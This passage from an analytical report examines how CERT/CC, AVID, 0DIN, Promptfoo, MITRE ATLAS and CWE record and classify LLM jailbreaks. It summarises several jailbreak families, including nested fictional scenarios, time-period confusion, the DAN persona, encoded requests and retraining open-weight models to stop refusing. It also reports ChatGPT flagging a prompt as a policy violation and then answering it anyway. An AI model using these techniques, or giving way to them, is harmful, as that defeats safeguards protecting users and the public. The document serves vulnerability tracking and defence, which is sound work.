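To decide how many IDs to assign, they compared gradient descent with floating-point arithmetic, the usual way for computers to handle fractions. Careless use of floating-point arithmetic causes vulnerabilities, but programmers know how to use it safely, so each faulty program gets its own CVE ID. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so the rules required a single CVE ID for everything affected.

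The authors concluded that, by the letter of the rules, VU#425163 seemed to deserve a CVE ID. But several of them, and several CERT/CC analysts, thought it belonged in a list of weakness types such as CWE. They were uneasy that it had no owner. They also pointed out that some models never receive input from an attacker, so a system that uses the algorithm is not necessarily exploitable. And many organisations require staff to fix anything with a CVE ID promptly, which would be impossible here.

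The paper makes no firm recommendation, as the authors could not tell whether the rules should change or the analysts should revise their intuitions. They did think most of the changes they described, including a common language for the two communities, would be worth the effort. Their reading of the rules is now out of date, because the current version defines a vulnerability more precisely and generally excludes bypasses of imperfect detection. The analysts' objections still apply to jailbreak families, which also have no owner and often have no complete fix.

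### Time Bandit

On 30 January 2025, CERT/CC published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (VU#733789), which describes a jailbreak called Time Bandit. The jailbreak exploits the model's confusion about the historical period in which a conversation is set. According to SC Media, Dave Kuszmar reported it through VINCE, CERT/CC's online coordination platform, after failing to reach OpenAI directly.

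CERT/CC reproduced the jailbreak several times. In its tests, ChatGPT removed the prompt and said the prompt violated the usage policies, but then answered it anyway.

OpenAI sent a statement thanking CERT/CC for disclosing the findings, and CERT/CC recorded that the company had mitigated the vulnerability. This is roughly how coordinated disclosure should work. A researcher who could not get the company's attention went to an intermediary, which confirmed the problem and obtained a response.

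The record is less useful for checking whether the jailbreak still works. The note gives no date for the mitigation and no version of the service in which it took effect. CERT/CC also publishes the note in a machine-readable format for security tools. That file has separate entries for the jailbreak's two routes, direct conversation and ChatGPT's search function, but its list of affected products is empty. Neither entry has a CVE ID.

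### Two jailbreak families, one number

Three months later, on 25 April 2025, CERT/CC published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* as VU#667211. It covers two families of jailbreak and chatbots from eight companies. Kuszmar reported the first family, called "Inception", in which the user places one fictional scenario inside another. Jacob Liddle reported the second, in which the user first asks the model how it should not reply to a request.

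Each jailbreak worked on several models with almost identical wording, which CERT/CC took as evidence of a "systemic weakness". It considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but thought their reach increased the risk. CERT/CC could not have made this point in a note about a single vendor.

The text of the note lists the services that each jailbreak affects. This list does not match the table below it, which gives each vendor's status for two sub-entries, VU#667211.1 and VU#667211.2.

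| Service | Inception: text | Inception: vendor status | Second jailbreak: text | Second jailbreak: vendor status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Affected | Not Affected | Affected | Unknown |
| ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Mistral AI | Affected | Unknown | Affected | Unknown |
| Meta AI | Affected | Unknown | Not listed | Unknown |
| Microsoft Copilot | Affected | No entry | Affected | No entry |

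The text lists a service as affected fifteen times. The vendor table confirms none of these listings and contradicts one. Each vendor marked "Unknown" also has a line stating that CERT/CC had received no statement from it, so the status may not reflect doubt about the text. But Meta and OpenAI have the same status for the second jailbreak, although the text lists ChatGPT, and not Meta AI, as affected. Microsoft is missing from the table.

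CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and DeepSeek on 6 March, 50 days before publication. Meta had 38 days' notice, and X, which the note lists as the vendor of Grok, had 17.

In the note's "Solution" section, CERT/CC wrote that various affected vendors had provided statements and altered their services, but the only statement in the table is DeepSeek's, and it does not mention a completed fix. Other companies may have replied privately, but a customer still could not tell which services had changed, when they had changed, or whether the changes stopped both jailbreaks.

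Nor does the note give the evidence behind the lists of affected services. It includes no model versions, number of attempts or attack success rate, and unlike the Time Bandit note it does not describe any testing by CERT/CC. The lists may well be right, but another researcher could not check them from the note. (What testing an "affected" status should require is a larger question.)

### What DeepSeek meant by "Not Affected"

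In a reply dated 27 March 2025, DeepSeek addressed an example that apparently showed its model revealing "internal parameters" and its system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator gives a model. DeepSeek had concluded that the model made these up and that no real information had leaked. It therefore classed the report as "a traditional jailbreak attack", in which someone uses a particular context to get around restrictions, and not as "an architectural-level vulnerability". It did not deny that Inception worked, and it promised to keep improving the model's protections.

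This position is coherent, because a model that invents a secret has not leaked one. But readers check a vendor's status to learn whether an attack works on its product, which is a different question. When CERT/CC's note on Heartbleed listed Wind River's VxWorks as safe, customers could assume the bug would not work there. DeepSeek's "Not Affected" status appears beside a statement that accepts the report as a jailbreak. A reader who saw only the status would probably conclude that Inception failed on DeepSeek, which the company had not claimed.

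For ordinary software, a vendor and a coordinator can usually agree on what the flaw is before they discuss which products have it. Here they had not, as CERT/CC was recording a way around safeguards and DeepSeek was responding to an alleged leak. A separate field for whether the vendor considers the behaviour a vulnerability would have let the record include both positions without contradiction.

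The problem is worse in the machine-readable version of the note. CERT/CC supports only two statuses in these files, "known affected" and "known not affected", so the six vendors marked "Unknown" are left out and only DeepSeek remains. The title of the Inception entry lists DeepSeek among the services whose safeguards the jailbreak bypasses, but the entry gives DeepSeek's status as "known not affected". A security tool that read only the status fields would find no affected vendors.

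The file also drops the sub-numbers. Both entries have the identifier VU#667211, so software cannot use it to tell the two families apart. Neither entry has a CVE ID, and CERT/CC does not explain why.

The descriptions also differ between the web page and the file. On the page, Inception is one fictional scenario inside another, while in the file the model imagines itself as a character in a structured environment. The second jailbreak involves posing as another AI only in the file, which also calls the method "prompt injection", although the user is the attacker. Someone with a similar jailbreak, such as a role-play with only one layer of fiction, could not tell from these descriptions whether it belonged under VU#667211. CERT/CC also did not explain how Inception relates to DeepInception, a jailbreak with a similar name that also uses nested scenes.

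VU#667211 was still useful as a shared reference. It showed that a coordinator can take a jailbreak report, notify competing companies and publish under one number without waiting for them to agree. It put DeepSeek's reasoning on the public record. It also gave journalists a common account to work from, and The Hacker News (2025) quoted CERT/CC's description of Inception when it covered both jailbreaks the following week. The note was much less useful for tracking which services were still susceptible, and CERT/CC last revised it on 29 April 2025, four days after publication.

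### Later notes

CERT/CC does update old notes, including those that cover more than one product. According to its list of updated notes, in September 2026 it updated a 2020 note about IP-in-IP, a networking protocol that can route traffic from any source by default. It also revised the Time Bandit note in July 2026, about eighteen months after publishing it. The revision history does not describe what changed, and the product list remained empty.

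The closest later note to VU#667211 is about missing safeguards, so it does not strictly describe a jailbreak, in which an attacker defeats safeguards that exist. *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency* (Kriplani, 2025), which CERT/CC published on 24 November as VU#649739, describes a Retell AI service that lets customers build telephone-calling agents that use OpenAI's models. According to the note, the service has too few restrictions, so an attacker could use it to make large numbers of convincing fraudulent calls.

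The note's table lists five vendors, all with the status "Unknown" for both sub-entries, and none had provided a statement. The text discusses only Retell AI and does not explain what the two sub-entries are. A customer of one of the other four vendors would learn that CERT/CC had contacted the company, but not whether its product had the same problem. The note does not list a CVE ID.

Jailbreaks do not seem to have become a regular subject of CERT/CC's notes. Four pages from its database, covering parts of June to October 2026, list sixty notes, none with a title that mentions a jailbreak. The AI-related notes concern the software around the models. In July, for example, CERT/CC published a note on six vulnerabilities in SGLang, a program for running language models, including some that involved data theft and exposed credentials. In September it updated a note on Hugging Face's Transformers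 library, which saved code from a remote source to disk before checking that the user had consented.

Other jailbreak notes may exist, because the sixty titles are a small share of a database of about 250 pages and don't cover most of the year after VU#667211. CERT/CC could also receive more reports through FLARE-AI, which routes reports of AI flaws to it.

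## How do databases of AI failures record jailbreaks?

Databases of AI failures record jailbreaks in large numbers, whereas CERT/CC writes about them only occasionally. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, numbers recurring failures separately from single occurrences, which looks well suited to jailbreak families. On 23 March 2026, however, all 63 records in AVID's *Database* with "Guardrail Jailbreak" in the title were reports of single occurrences. Mozilla's 0DIN programme and Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI applications, keep their own catalogues. The three differ in what one entry covers, so their totals don't measure the same thing.

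### Vulnerabilities and reports

The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US nonprofit, runs the AVID database, which defines a vulnerability as a recurring failure mode and a report as one occurrence with supporting evidence. Identifiers mark vulnerabilities with a V and reports with an R, as in AVID-2022-V001 and AVID-2022-R0001. The year in an identifier is not always the year of the failure. AVID-2026-R0001 covers a flaw that dates from September 2024.

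AVID-2022-V001 shows how the two types of record are linked. AVID (2022) published it on 23 December 2022 to record gender bias in bert-base-uncased, an early language model that fills in missing words. It links to two reports. R0001 describes a test using a metric called HONEST, and R0003 describes one using WinoBias, a dataset that tests for gender stereotypes about professions. Two tests with different methods therefore support the same claim, and AVID could add a third without changing the identifier that people cite for the bias.

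AVID's documentation uses the same record as an example but lists the two reports as R0001 and R0002. This looks like a mistake, because R0002 is about a different model, xlm-roberta-base. The bias in that model has its own vulnerability number, V002.

The failure in V001 recurs across tests of a single model, whereas a jailbreak family recurs across models. AVID did not always limit a vulnerability to one model. For example, AVID-2023-V006 covers one attack on the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran. If AVID gave vulnerability numbers to jailbreaks, it would have to decide whether a jailbreak that works on ten chatbots is one vulnerability or ten.

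AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines AI vulnerabilities to include unintentional failures, such as demographic bias or poor-quality data, as well as security flaws that an attacker could exploit. A jailbreak easily fits this broad definition, so AVID would not have to decide whether a jailbreak harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, the question that causes the most trouble under the CVE rules.

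AVID also sorts reports into four types, according to how much quantitative evidence they contain:

- an Issue is a judgement from one sample or a handful;
- an Advisory is a judgement from several incidents;
- a Measurement has data and a metric;
- a Detection is a Measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical.

Both of the reports behind V001 are Detections.

### A jailbreak report, field by field

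Most of AVID's jailbreak reports come from either 0DIN, which pays researchers for flaws they find in generative AI, or garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA. Garak sends a model a set of test prompts, called a probe, and then runs one or more detectors on the responses. The table compares a report from each source.

| Field | AVID-2026-R0067 | AVID-2026-R0291 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0DIN | garak scan |
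| Affected models | 19, from nine companies | OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, hosted by Together AI |
| Evidence | One score per model, from 50 to 95 | Results from two detectors, three attempts each |
| Taxonomy tags | 0DIN's category, strategy and technique | AVID's risk domain, subcategory and lifecycle stage |
| Report type | Measurement | Measurement |
| Date reported | 19 February 2026 | 10 March 2026 |

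The title of AVID's report R0067 describes a "Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak" and adds a nickname for the tactic. The details field, a short prose summary, calls the jailbreak a prompt injection vulnerability, although the user is the attacker. CERT/CC's machine-readable file on VU#667211 contains the same confusion.

The evidence is a table of test scores, such as 91 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 50 for Llama 4 Maverick. The table lists the type of request and the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, but it doesn't include the number of attempts or define the score. A score of 91 could mean that the model complied in 91% of attempts, or that a single answer contained 91% of what the testers wanted.

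The table also contains no scores below 50. If a chatbot is missing, readers cannot tell whether it resisted the jailbreak or 0DIN never tested it. Even so, the table provides more evidence than CERT/CC published for any of the services in VU#667211.

A separate field lists the same 19 products as affected and labels each a "Model" or a "System". The labels presumably distinguish a model's weights from a service built around them, but Qwen Plus is labelled a model while Qwen Max and Qwen Turbo are labelled systems. The field has no version numbers beyond those in the product names, so GPT-4o has one line even though OpenAI released several versions of it.

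The tags come from 0DIN's own taxonomy, which has three levels. R0067 falls under "Stratagems", then "Meta Prompting", then "Deceptive Formatting". The lowest level is the nearest thing in the record to a jailbreak family, but it is only a tag, so researchers have no AVID number to cite for the family.

The remaining fields hold references to outside sources, a credit (here "Anonymous") and the date. Of the 63 jailbreak reports, 57 are dated 19 February 2026, which suggests that AVID imported them together. The models in R0067 include GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in 2024, so the jailbreak may be considerably older than its report.

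### When a scanner supplies the evidence

DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a persona that users asked ChatGPT to adopt in some of the earliest well-known jailbreaks. Garak has a group of probes based on it. AVID (2026) recorded the result of running one of these probes on gpt-oss-20b as R0291. The model passed all three attempts according to one detector and failed all three according to the other.

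Judging by their names, one detector seems to check whether the model took on the DAN persona, and the other whether it failed to refuse. One possible explanation is that the model ignored the persona but still answered the question. The report does not include the responses, so readers cannot check this.

Three attempts are very few, but a larger test of the same model had a similar result. In AVID's report R0290, gpt-oss-20b passed all 127 attempts according to the persona detector but only 67 (52.8%) according to the other detector, so whether this jailbreak "affects" the model depends on which detector one trusts.

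AVID defines a report as an occurrence of a failure mode, but some of its reports contain no failure. Report R0313 (AVID, 2026), for example, covers a probe on which gpt-oss-20b passed all 32 attempts. Negative results are useful, and R0067 would be a better record if it had some, but anyone who uses the number of reports to measure how often models fail will get too high a figure.

The explanatory text can also mislead. The details field in R0291 describes the probe as a test of "caching behavior". AutoDAN is a published method for generating jailbreak prompts automatically, and "cached" in the probe's name presumably means that garak reuses prompts it already has. A reader who didn't know this might not realise that the report concerns a jailbreak.

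### The 2026 rebuild

AVID used to cover all kinds of machine learning. Its older vulnerability records include the crashes linked to MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, and a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray. In 2026 it narrowed its scope to general-purpose AI, as Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID*. It now covers open-weight generative models, closed services such as ChatGPT and Claude, developer tools, and complete applications and agents. AVID kept its records from before 2025 but marked them as legacy entries because it chose them under the broader scope.

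The release added 277 reports. Some came from garak, 0DIN and Inspect AI, a framework for running safety evaluations. Others covered CVE records for flaws in AI software, including a batch for the OpenClaw agent. The rest covered failures reported by companies such as Wiz and Mindgard.

Majumdar also announced that AVID would add no new vulnerability records for now, because the community had not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. AVID wants to work with other organisations on a standard definition first. This is a reasonable precaution for a small project, but it leaves jailbreak families without the type of record that fits them best. For example, AVID has six reports on a garak probe called DanInTheWild, each covering a different model. No shared number connects these reports, though they could all be grouped under a single vulnerability, as the two bias reports are under V001.

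The rebuild also changed how AVID classifies failures. Every record used to follow AVID's own taxonomy, which groups risks into security, ethics and performance. The taxonomy also has a view for developers, with six stages from business understanding to deployment. AVID's *Taxonomy Library* now lists this taxonomy as one of several and shares taxonomies in MISP, a standard machine-readable format. A record can also include MITRE ATLAS techniques, a CVSS score or an organisation's own categories.

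The mapping lets a security team and a policy team work from the same evidence, as Majumdar points out. It is only useful if someone has filled it in. R0067 has 0DIN's tags but none of AVID's, while R0291 has AVID's tags, including the subcategory "Adversarial Example", but none of 0DIN's. Neither has an ATLAS technique or a CVSS score, so a search by any one of these schemes would miss at least one of the two reports.

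AVID has also added a tool that drafts a report from a web address. An AI agent reads the page and fills in the fields, producing a report that is ready to submit. Majumdar writes that almost all of AVID's early contributors had found filling in the long form a pain. The tool should bring in more reports, but could also bring in more duplicates. If two people submitted different news stories about the same jailbreak, the drafts might use different names for it and list different models. Majumdar does not describe a step where someone would check for such matches.

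### How many jailbreaks does AVID contain?

On 23 March 2026, AVID listed 39 vulnerability records and 740 reports, 707 of which had 2026 numbers. None of the vulnerability records was newer than 2023, so all are now legacy entries. AVID planned to publish a new release every week or two, so the number of reports has probably grown since.

The 63 AVID reports with "Guardrail Jailbreak" in the title fall between R0059 and R0124. Fifty cover multiple models, and the other 13 each cover one product, such as OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 or Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus. AVID classifies 52 of the reports as Measurements and 11 as Issues, a category for reports based on a handful of samples at most.

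None of the 39 vulnerability records mentions a jailbreak in its title. The closest are two records from 2023 about getting a chatbot to run code, one of which describes the method as "just by asking politely".

Sixty-three is a minimum, because many scanner reports concern jailbreaks without using the word. The DAN probes add 18, three for each of the six models, for a total of 81. Other garak probes hide a request in an encoding such as Morse code or rephrase it in the past tense. Whether these count as jailbreaks depends on what they ask the model to do, which is not clear from the titles. There are also six reports about evading products that screen prompts, including Meta's Prompt Guard and Microsoft's Prompt Shield, regardless of which model the product protects.

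AVID's total of 740 reports is a poor measure of how often models fail. Garak scans of six models produced 511 of them, because AVID creates a separate report for each combination of model and probe. Five of the six models have 88 reports each, so scanning another model with the same probes would add about 88 identifiers, even if the scan found nothing new.

### 0DIN's disclosures

Mozilla founded the 0Day Investigative Network (0DIN) in 2024 to reward researchers who responsibly report flaws in generative AI. 0DIN publishes a page for each disclosure, with a summary, a severity rating, the affected models and the "security boundary" that the attack crosses, which for a jailbreak is "Guardrail Jailbreak". 0DIN also sells a scanner that it says has more than 400 attack probes based on bug bounties and its own research.

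0DIN does not make most of a disclosure public. For *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Super Short Prompt"*, which corresponds to AVID-2026-R0086, it reserves the full prompts, their variants and their detection signatures for customers of its threat feed. This makes the jailbreak harder to copy and lets 0DIN sell the details, but an outside researcher who has found a similar jailbreak cannot tell from the public summary whether it is the same one.

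0DIN identifies each disclosure by a "Case GUID", a string of 32 letters and digits in five groups. Computers can generate these strings without a central authority, and two are very unlikely to be the same. However, the strings are impractical as names in conversation or headlines. Unlike CVE IDs, they don't contain a year, and because they aren't sequential, they don't show how many disclosures 0DIN has made.

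The programme seems to have been active into 2026 at least. Six of the jailbreak reports in AVID have their own dates, two in October 2025 and four in January and February 2026. Another disclosure, 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Interactive Lab Worksheet" Tactic*, is missing from AVID's March list, either because 0DIN published it later or because AVID did not import it.

### Promptfoo's research findings

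In September 2026, Promptfoo's *Language Model Security Database* had 985 research findings and covered 1,119 evaluated models. Its most recent analysis date was 9 September. Each entry summarises a finding from a published paper, with a title, a description and the models the researchers tested. The entries at the top of the list each cite one paper.

The number of models per entry varies widely. One entry, about a method that alternates between two ways of improving a jailbreak prompt, lists 30 models, and another, about requests written as poetry, lists 25. Some entries give the models as "Not reported". Promptfoo includes only models that the cited paper explicitly evaluated, and treats the measurements as the researchers' own unless it mentions independent verification.

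Not all of the 985 entries in this collection are jailbreaks. About six of the first ten are jailbreaks in the ordinary sense. The rest include an automated way to plant backdoors during training, an attack on robots through text written on walls, and chatbots that drift from their intended purpose because their developers set too few limits.

Giving each finding its own entry helps readers follow the research but is less suitable for identifying a jailbreak family, because researchers publish many papers on variations of the same idea. Two teams that test similar role-play prompts and give them different names would probably get two entries. The entries in Promptfoo's list also have titles but no numbers, so anyone citing one would have to use its title.

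### Six models, one jailbreak

If a jailbreak works on all six models a researcher tests, the number of entries depends on which database records the result.

| Catalogue | What one entry covers | Identifier | Entries for this jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVID vulnerability | A recurring failure mode | AVID-year-V and a number | One or six, as past practice varied; no new records for now |
| AVID report, from 0DIN | A tactic and the models it worked on | AVID-year-R and a number | One |
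| AVID report, from garak | One probe on one model | AVID-year-R and a number | Six |
| 0DIN | A disclosure by a researcher | Case GUID | One |
| Promptfoo | A finding from a published paper | Title only | One per paper |

The two kinds of AVID report have the same form of identifier but very different contents, so readers can't tell from a report number whether the evidence concerns one model or many. R0067 would have been 19 reports if AVID had recorded it as it records garak scans, and the six DanInTheWild reports would have been one if AVID had recorded them as it records 0DIN's disclosures.

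None of these entries covers a family. 0DIN's disclosures come closest to covering a technique, since most of those in AVID describe a method that works on several models. Even these are narrower than a family, and many could share an entry under the definition used here. At least three of the titles AVID imported refer to storytelling or acting, and several others refer to different encodings.

### Duplicates, checks and outside use

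The same finding can have several identifiers. One disclosure has a GUID in 0DIN's catalogue and the number AVID-2026-R0060 in AVID's. 0DIN published the full version because it is related to a probe released for garak and for Microsoft's scanner PyRIT, according to 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Hex Recipe Book" Tactic*. If AVID imports garak scans that use the probe, each model scanned will get another report. The nickname in the title is the easiest way to match the 0DIN and AVID entries, but a probe's name may not include it.

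AVID also copies records that have identifiers elsewhere. According to its documentation, its software can turn an ATLAS case study or a CVE record into an AVID report. This does little harm when the original identifier is easy to see. By March 2026, 93 report titles included a CVE ID, so readers could easily match those reports to their CVE records. Jailbreaks have no common identifier like this to include in a title.

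AVID's coverage depends on which sources it can import. All six models in its garak scans have downloadable weights, so its evidence on jailbreaks of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini comes mainly from 0DIN. Time Bandit and Inception, the best-known jailbreaks in CERT/CC's notes, do not appear by name in the March list. They could be listed under other nicknames, but it is impossible to tell from the titles.

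Promptfoo has the clearest account of how it checks entries. New papers enter a queue, and a person must review and approve each one before publication. AVID's records would benefit from a similar check, given the mislabelled jailbreak in R0067 and the odd description in R0291. R0201 and R0252 are also missing from AVID's 2026 list without explanation, as are ten of the first 35 numbers from 2025. When a CNA rejects a CVE ID, by contrast, the number stays in the list with an explanation, so anyone who has cited it can find out what happened.

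There is little sign that people outside these projects cite the identifiers for individual jailbreaks, but AVID's taxonomy has had some use elsewhere. According to Giskard's documentation page *AVID*, reports from its AI model scanner show the relevant AVID categories for each problem by default. A category such as "Adversarial Example" identifies the kind of problem but could cover thousands of different jailbreaks.

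## How do MITRE ATLAS and CWE classify jailbreaks?

MITRE ATLAS has one identifier for jailbreaks, AML.T0054, which covers every family on every model. CWE, the list of weakness types, has two entries that look relevant, but both concern products built around a model, so neither fits a jailbreak of the model alone. ATLAS and CWE give people shared terms for describing an attack or a flaw, but they don't record which products are vulnerable or whether anyone has fixed them.

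### How ATLAS is organised

ATLAS describes attacks by their tactics and techniques. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as stealing passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. ATLAS also contains case studies, which break particular attacks down into techniques, and mitigations, which are defences against those techniques.

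Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) has 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to AI.

Suppose an attacker wants money from a shop whose AI assistant can issue refunds. An analyst could describe the attack with four techniques:

- AML.T0065, LLM Prompt Crafting, for rewriting a prompt until it works reliably;
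- AML.T0051.000, direct prompt injection, for sending the prompt to the assistant;
- AML.T0054, LLM Jailbreak, for getting the assistant to drop its restrictions;
- AML.T0053, AI Agent Tool Invocation, for using the refund tool.

If the same four numbers appeared in a report of an attack on a bank's chatbot, a reader would know that the two attacks followed a similar course, even if the prompts had nothing in common.

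ATLAS can list a technique before any criminal has used it, and it labels each technique's maturity as "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized". insidejob's *LLM Jailbreak*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS entry, explains "Demonstrated" as shown in research or controlled environments. "Realized" presumably means that attackers have used the technique in practice.

MITRE does not seem to apply the labels consistently. It labels deepfake-assisted phishing only "Feasible", although the entry links to reports of actual frauds, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. The labels are a rough guide at best to how often attackers use a technique.

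### What AML.T0054 covers

MITRE defines a jailbreak as inducing a language model to ignore, circumvent or override its safety behaviours or guardrails so that it produces outputs it should withhold. An attacker can do this with prompts or by changing the model.

The entry lists nine common strategies for writing jailbreak prompts and cites a guide by Promptfoo. The strategies include role-play, fiction, encoding, demanding a strict output format and escalating gradually over several messages. The entry also covers algorithms that generate jailbreak prompts. Some automate the strategies people use by hand, while others search for strings that look like nonsense but work as jailbreaks.

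Changing the model requires access to its weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to refuse less often, edit parts of it or remove its guardrails. They can then publish the "uncensored" version in a public model registry.

In both cases the model answers what it was supposed to refuse, so it makes some sense to classify them as a single technique. However, the defences are very different. A company that runs a chatbot can filter encoded requests, but it cannot filter requests to a modified copy of its model on someone else's computer. A defender cannot tell from the identifier AML.T0054 which of these problems they have.

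PromptRiskDB, another third-party copy of the entry, lists the technique under two tactics, Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation. Neither fits perfectly. ATLAS describes Defense Evasion as an attempt to avoid detection by AI-enabled security software, such as a malware detector. A user who persuades a chatbot to answer a forbidden question is not usually hiding from such software, so AML.T0054 extends the tactic to include evading the model's own guidelines.

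Privilege Escalation means gaining higher-level permissions. The term describes the refund attack well, since the attacker gets to use a tool that customers should not control. It hardly applies to a chatbot that can only write text, because there are no further permissions to gain.

A plain jailbreak fits ATLAS much more easily than it fits the CVE rules, because an analyst can use AML.T0054 without showing a security impact. ATLAS has separate techniques for what the attacker does next, such as leaking data, generating malicious commands or running a phishing campaign. It also has an entry for harm to society, AML.T0048.002, whose example is children seeing vulgar content.

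### A definition that has changed

MITRE created AML.T0054 on 25 October 2023 and has since rewritten it. In the older wording that insidejob preserves, the attacker puts the model into a state where it "will freely respond to user input", bypassing any restrictions. That wording suggests a model is either jailbroken or not. The current definition refers to particular outputs the model should withhold, which better describes a chatbot that complies on one subject but still refuses others.

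The older text also divided jailbreaks into white-box, which required access to the model's internals, and black-box, which did not. The white-box category already included retraining a model to weaken its safeguards, so the inclusion of changes to weights is not new. The current text applies the white-box and black-box distinction only to algorithms that generate prompts. It describes the strategies people use at much greater length, which is more helpful for recognising a jailbreak in a chat log.

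The older wording cites a survey from July 2024, so it cannot be exactly what MITRE published in 2023. The current wording cites a January 2026 paper on a multi-turn jailbreak called Echo Chamber, so it dates from 2026, probably no later than 27 May, when the entry was last modified. Most ATLAS techniques have the same modification date, including many unrelated to language models. MITRE probably made a bulk change that day, so the date is otherwise weak evidence of when the wording changed.

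The maturity label has also changed, from "Demonstrated" to "Realized". PromptRiskDB lists the newer references but still has the older label, which suggests that MITRE upgraded the label after rewriting the text. The entry gives no reason for the upgrade. Most of its references are research papers, but one is a news story about a jailbreak of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant.

The ID AML.T0054 stayed the same throughout, so older citations still work, but a 2024 record and a 2026 record that cite it may rely on different definitions. Jailbreak labels based on ATLAS should therefore include the ATLAS version.

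### Prompt injection, crafting and obfuscation

At least three other ATLAS techniques overlap with jailbreaking. The broadest is AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection, which covers malicious prompts that make a model act in unintended ways. It has three sub-techniques, based on how the prompt reaches the model. A direct injection comes from the user. An indirect one comes from another source the model reads, such as a website or database. A triggered one takes effect when a user action or system event sets it off.

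MITRE lists harmful content as an example of what an attacker might want from a direct prompt injection. A typed request that gets a chatbot to write such content is therefore both a prompt injection and a jailbreak. This may explain why AVID and CERT/CC sometimes describe jailbreaks as prompt injections. That usage is consistent with ATLAS, but it is confusing if prompt injection is taken to mean an attack on an application's operator or user.

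Prompt injection and jailbreaking can still occur separately. A hidden instruction in an email is an indirect prompt injection even if there is no safeguard for it to bypass, and someone who retrains a model to stop refusing has jailbroken it without injecting a prompt.

MITRE's *LLM Prompt Crafting* (AML.T0065) covers preparation, in which attackers use what they know about a target to write prompts that bypass its defences, and revise them until they work consistently. An attacker can jailbreak a model with little crafting by copying a published prompt, or spend a week crafting a prompt that never works.

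The fourth technique, AML.T0068, covers hiding malicious text from people or detection systems, for example by matching its colour to the background. It also includes encoding a prompt to get past guardrails, which AML.T0054 lists as a jailbreak strategy.

| ATLAS technique | What it describes | Created | Sub-techniques | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection | Malicious instructions that reach the model | October 2023 | Three | Realized |
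| AML.T0054, LLM Jailbreak | Overcoming the model's safeguards | October 2023 | None | Realized |
| AML.T0065, LLM Prompt Crafting | Writing and refining the prompt | March 2025 | None | Realized |
| AML.T0068, LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Hiding the prompt's content | March 2025 | None | Demonstrated |

An encoded jailbreak could reasonably have all four labels. This is fine in an account of a single attack, since each label describes a different aspect of it, but it makes searching harder because one analyst might use only AML.T0054 and another only AML.T0068 for the same jailbreak.

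### One number for every family

ATLAS version 2026.07 has no sub-techniques for jailbreaks. The nine strategies in AML.T0054 are headings in a list and have no identifiers of their own. Time Bandit, the DAN persona and both jailbreaks in CERT/CC's note VU#667211 would all be classified as AML.T0054. A security team could use that identifier to count jailbreaks of any kind, but not to tell a colleague which one to test for.

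MITRE could give individual jailbreak strategies their own ATLAS identifiers without changing the format. In November 2025 it added the "triggered" sub-technique to prompt injection, two years after creating the parent technique. If it did the same for role-play or encoding, existing records tagged AML.T0054 would still be correct, only less specific than new ones. It would be hard to choose sub-techniques that analysts could apply consistently, since many jailbreaks combine several strategies.

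However, reorganising can change existing numbers. AML.T0048.004, which covers the theft of AI intellectual property, has a creation date of May 2021, about 17 months before its parent's. MITRE apparently moved an older entry under the new parent. A catalogue that used ATLAS numbers as its only names for jailbreak families would have to track such moves.

### Two weaknesses in CWE

CWE classifies flaws by the mistake in the product, whatever method the attacker uses. Heartbleed, for example, is assigned to CWE-125, which covers any program that reads beyond the intended area of memory. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), version 5.0 of CWE, released on 28 October, listed 956 weaknesses. An entry typically explains the mistake, how it arises, how to detect it and how to avoid it.

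CWE-1427 appears in the CVE records for GitLab and Windsurf flaws in which the model could not tell outside data from the developer's instructions. Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, and CWE's AI Working Group gave feedback. It is a subtype of CWE-77, command injection, in which a program mistakes data for a command. The comparison fits an email assistant that obeys instructions in a stranger's message.

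CWE-1427 fits jailbreaks less well. When a user asks a chatbot a forbidden question in code, the model may correctly treat the text as coming from the user, not the developer, and still fail to refuse. The entry fits better when the user claims that the developer's rules no longer apply and the model accepts the claim, but this is only one of several jailbreak strategies. According to the entry's guidance, as CIRCL reproduces it, jailbreaking may have a different root cause and may need a different CWE.

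MITRE's *CWE-1426* covers products that use generative AI without adequately checking that its outputs comply with the intended "security, content, or privacy policy". The inclusion of content policy makes the entry relevant to jailbreaks, most of which violate such a policy. The entry also warns that developers may overestimate the protection they get from input filters and model alignment (training a model to behave as intended).

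MITRE discourages people from using CWE-1426 to classify real vulnerabilities. Its AI Working Group wrote the entry in June and July 2024 and published it quickly, intending to add to it later. According to MITRE, the entry may change, and people may misuse it for other output-related problems. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists three CVE records that cite CWE-1426 anyway, including one for GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code.

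MITRE's comparison of CWE 5.0 with the previous version lists no change to either entry's name, description or relationships, the fields MITRE considers critical to an entry's meaning.

### When there is no application

Suppose someone runs an open-weight model on a laptop with no filter and no system prompt. The model refuses a request in plain English but answers the same request in code. Neither CWE entry fits this case. CWE-1427 applies only when the user's text can be confused with developer instructions, and this setup has none. CWE-1426 applies only to a product that calls the model and should check its answers, and no such product is involved here.

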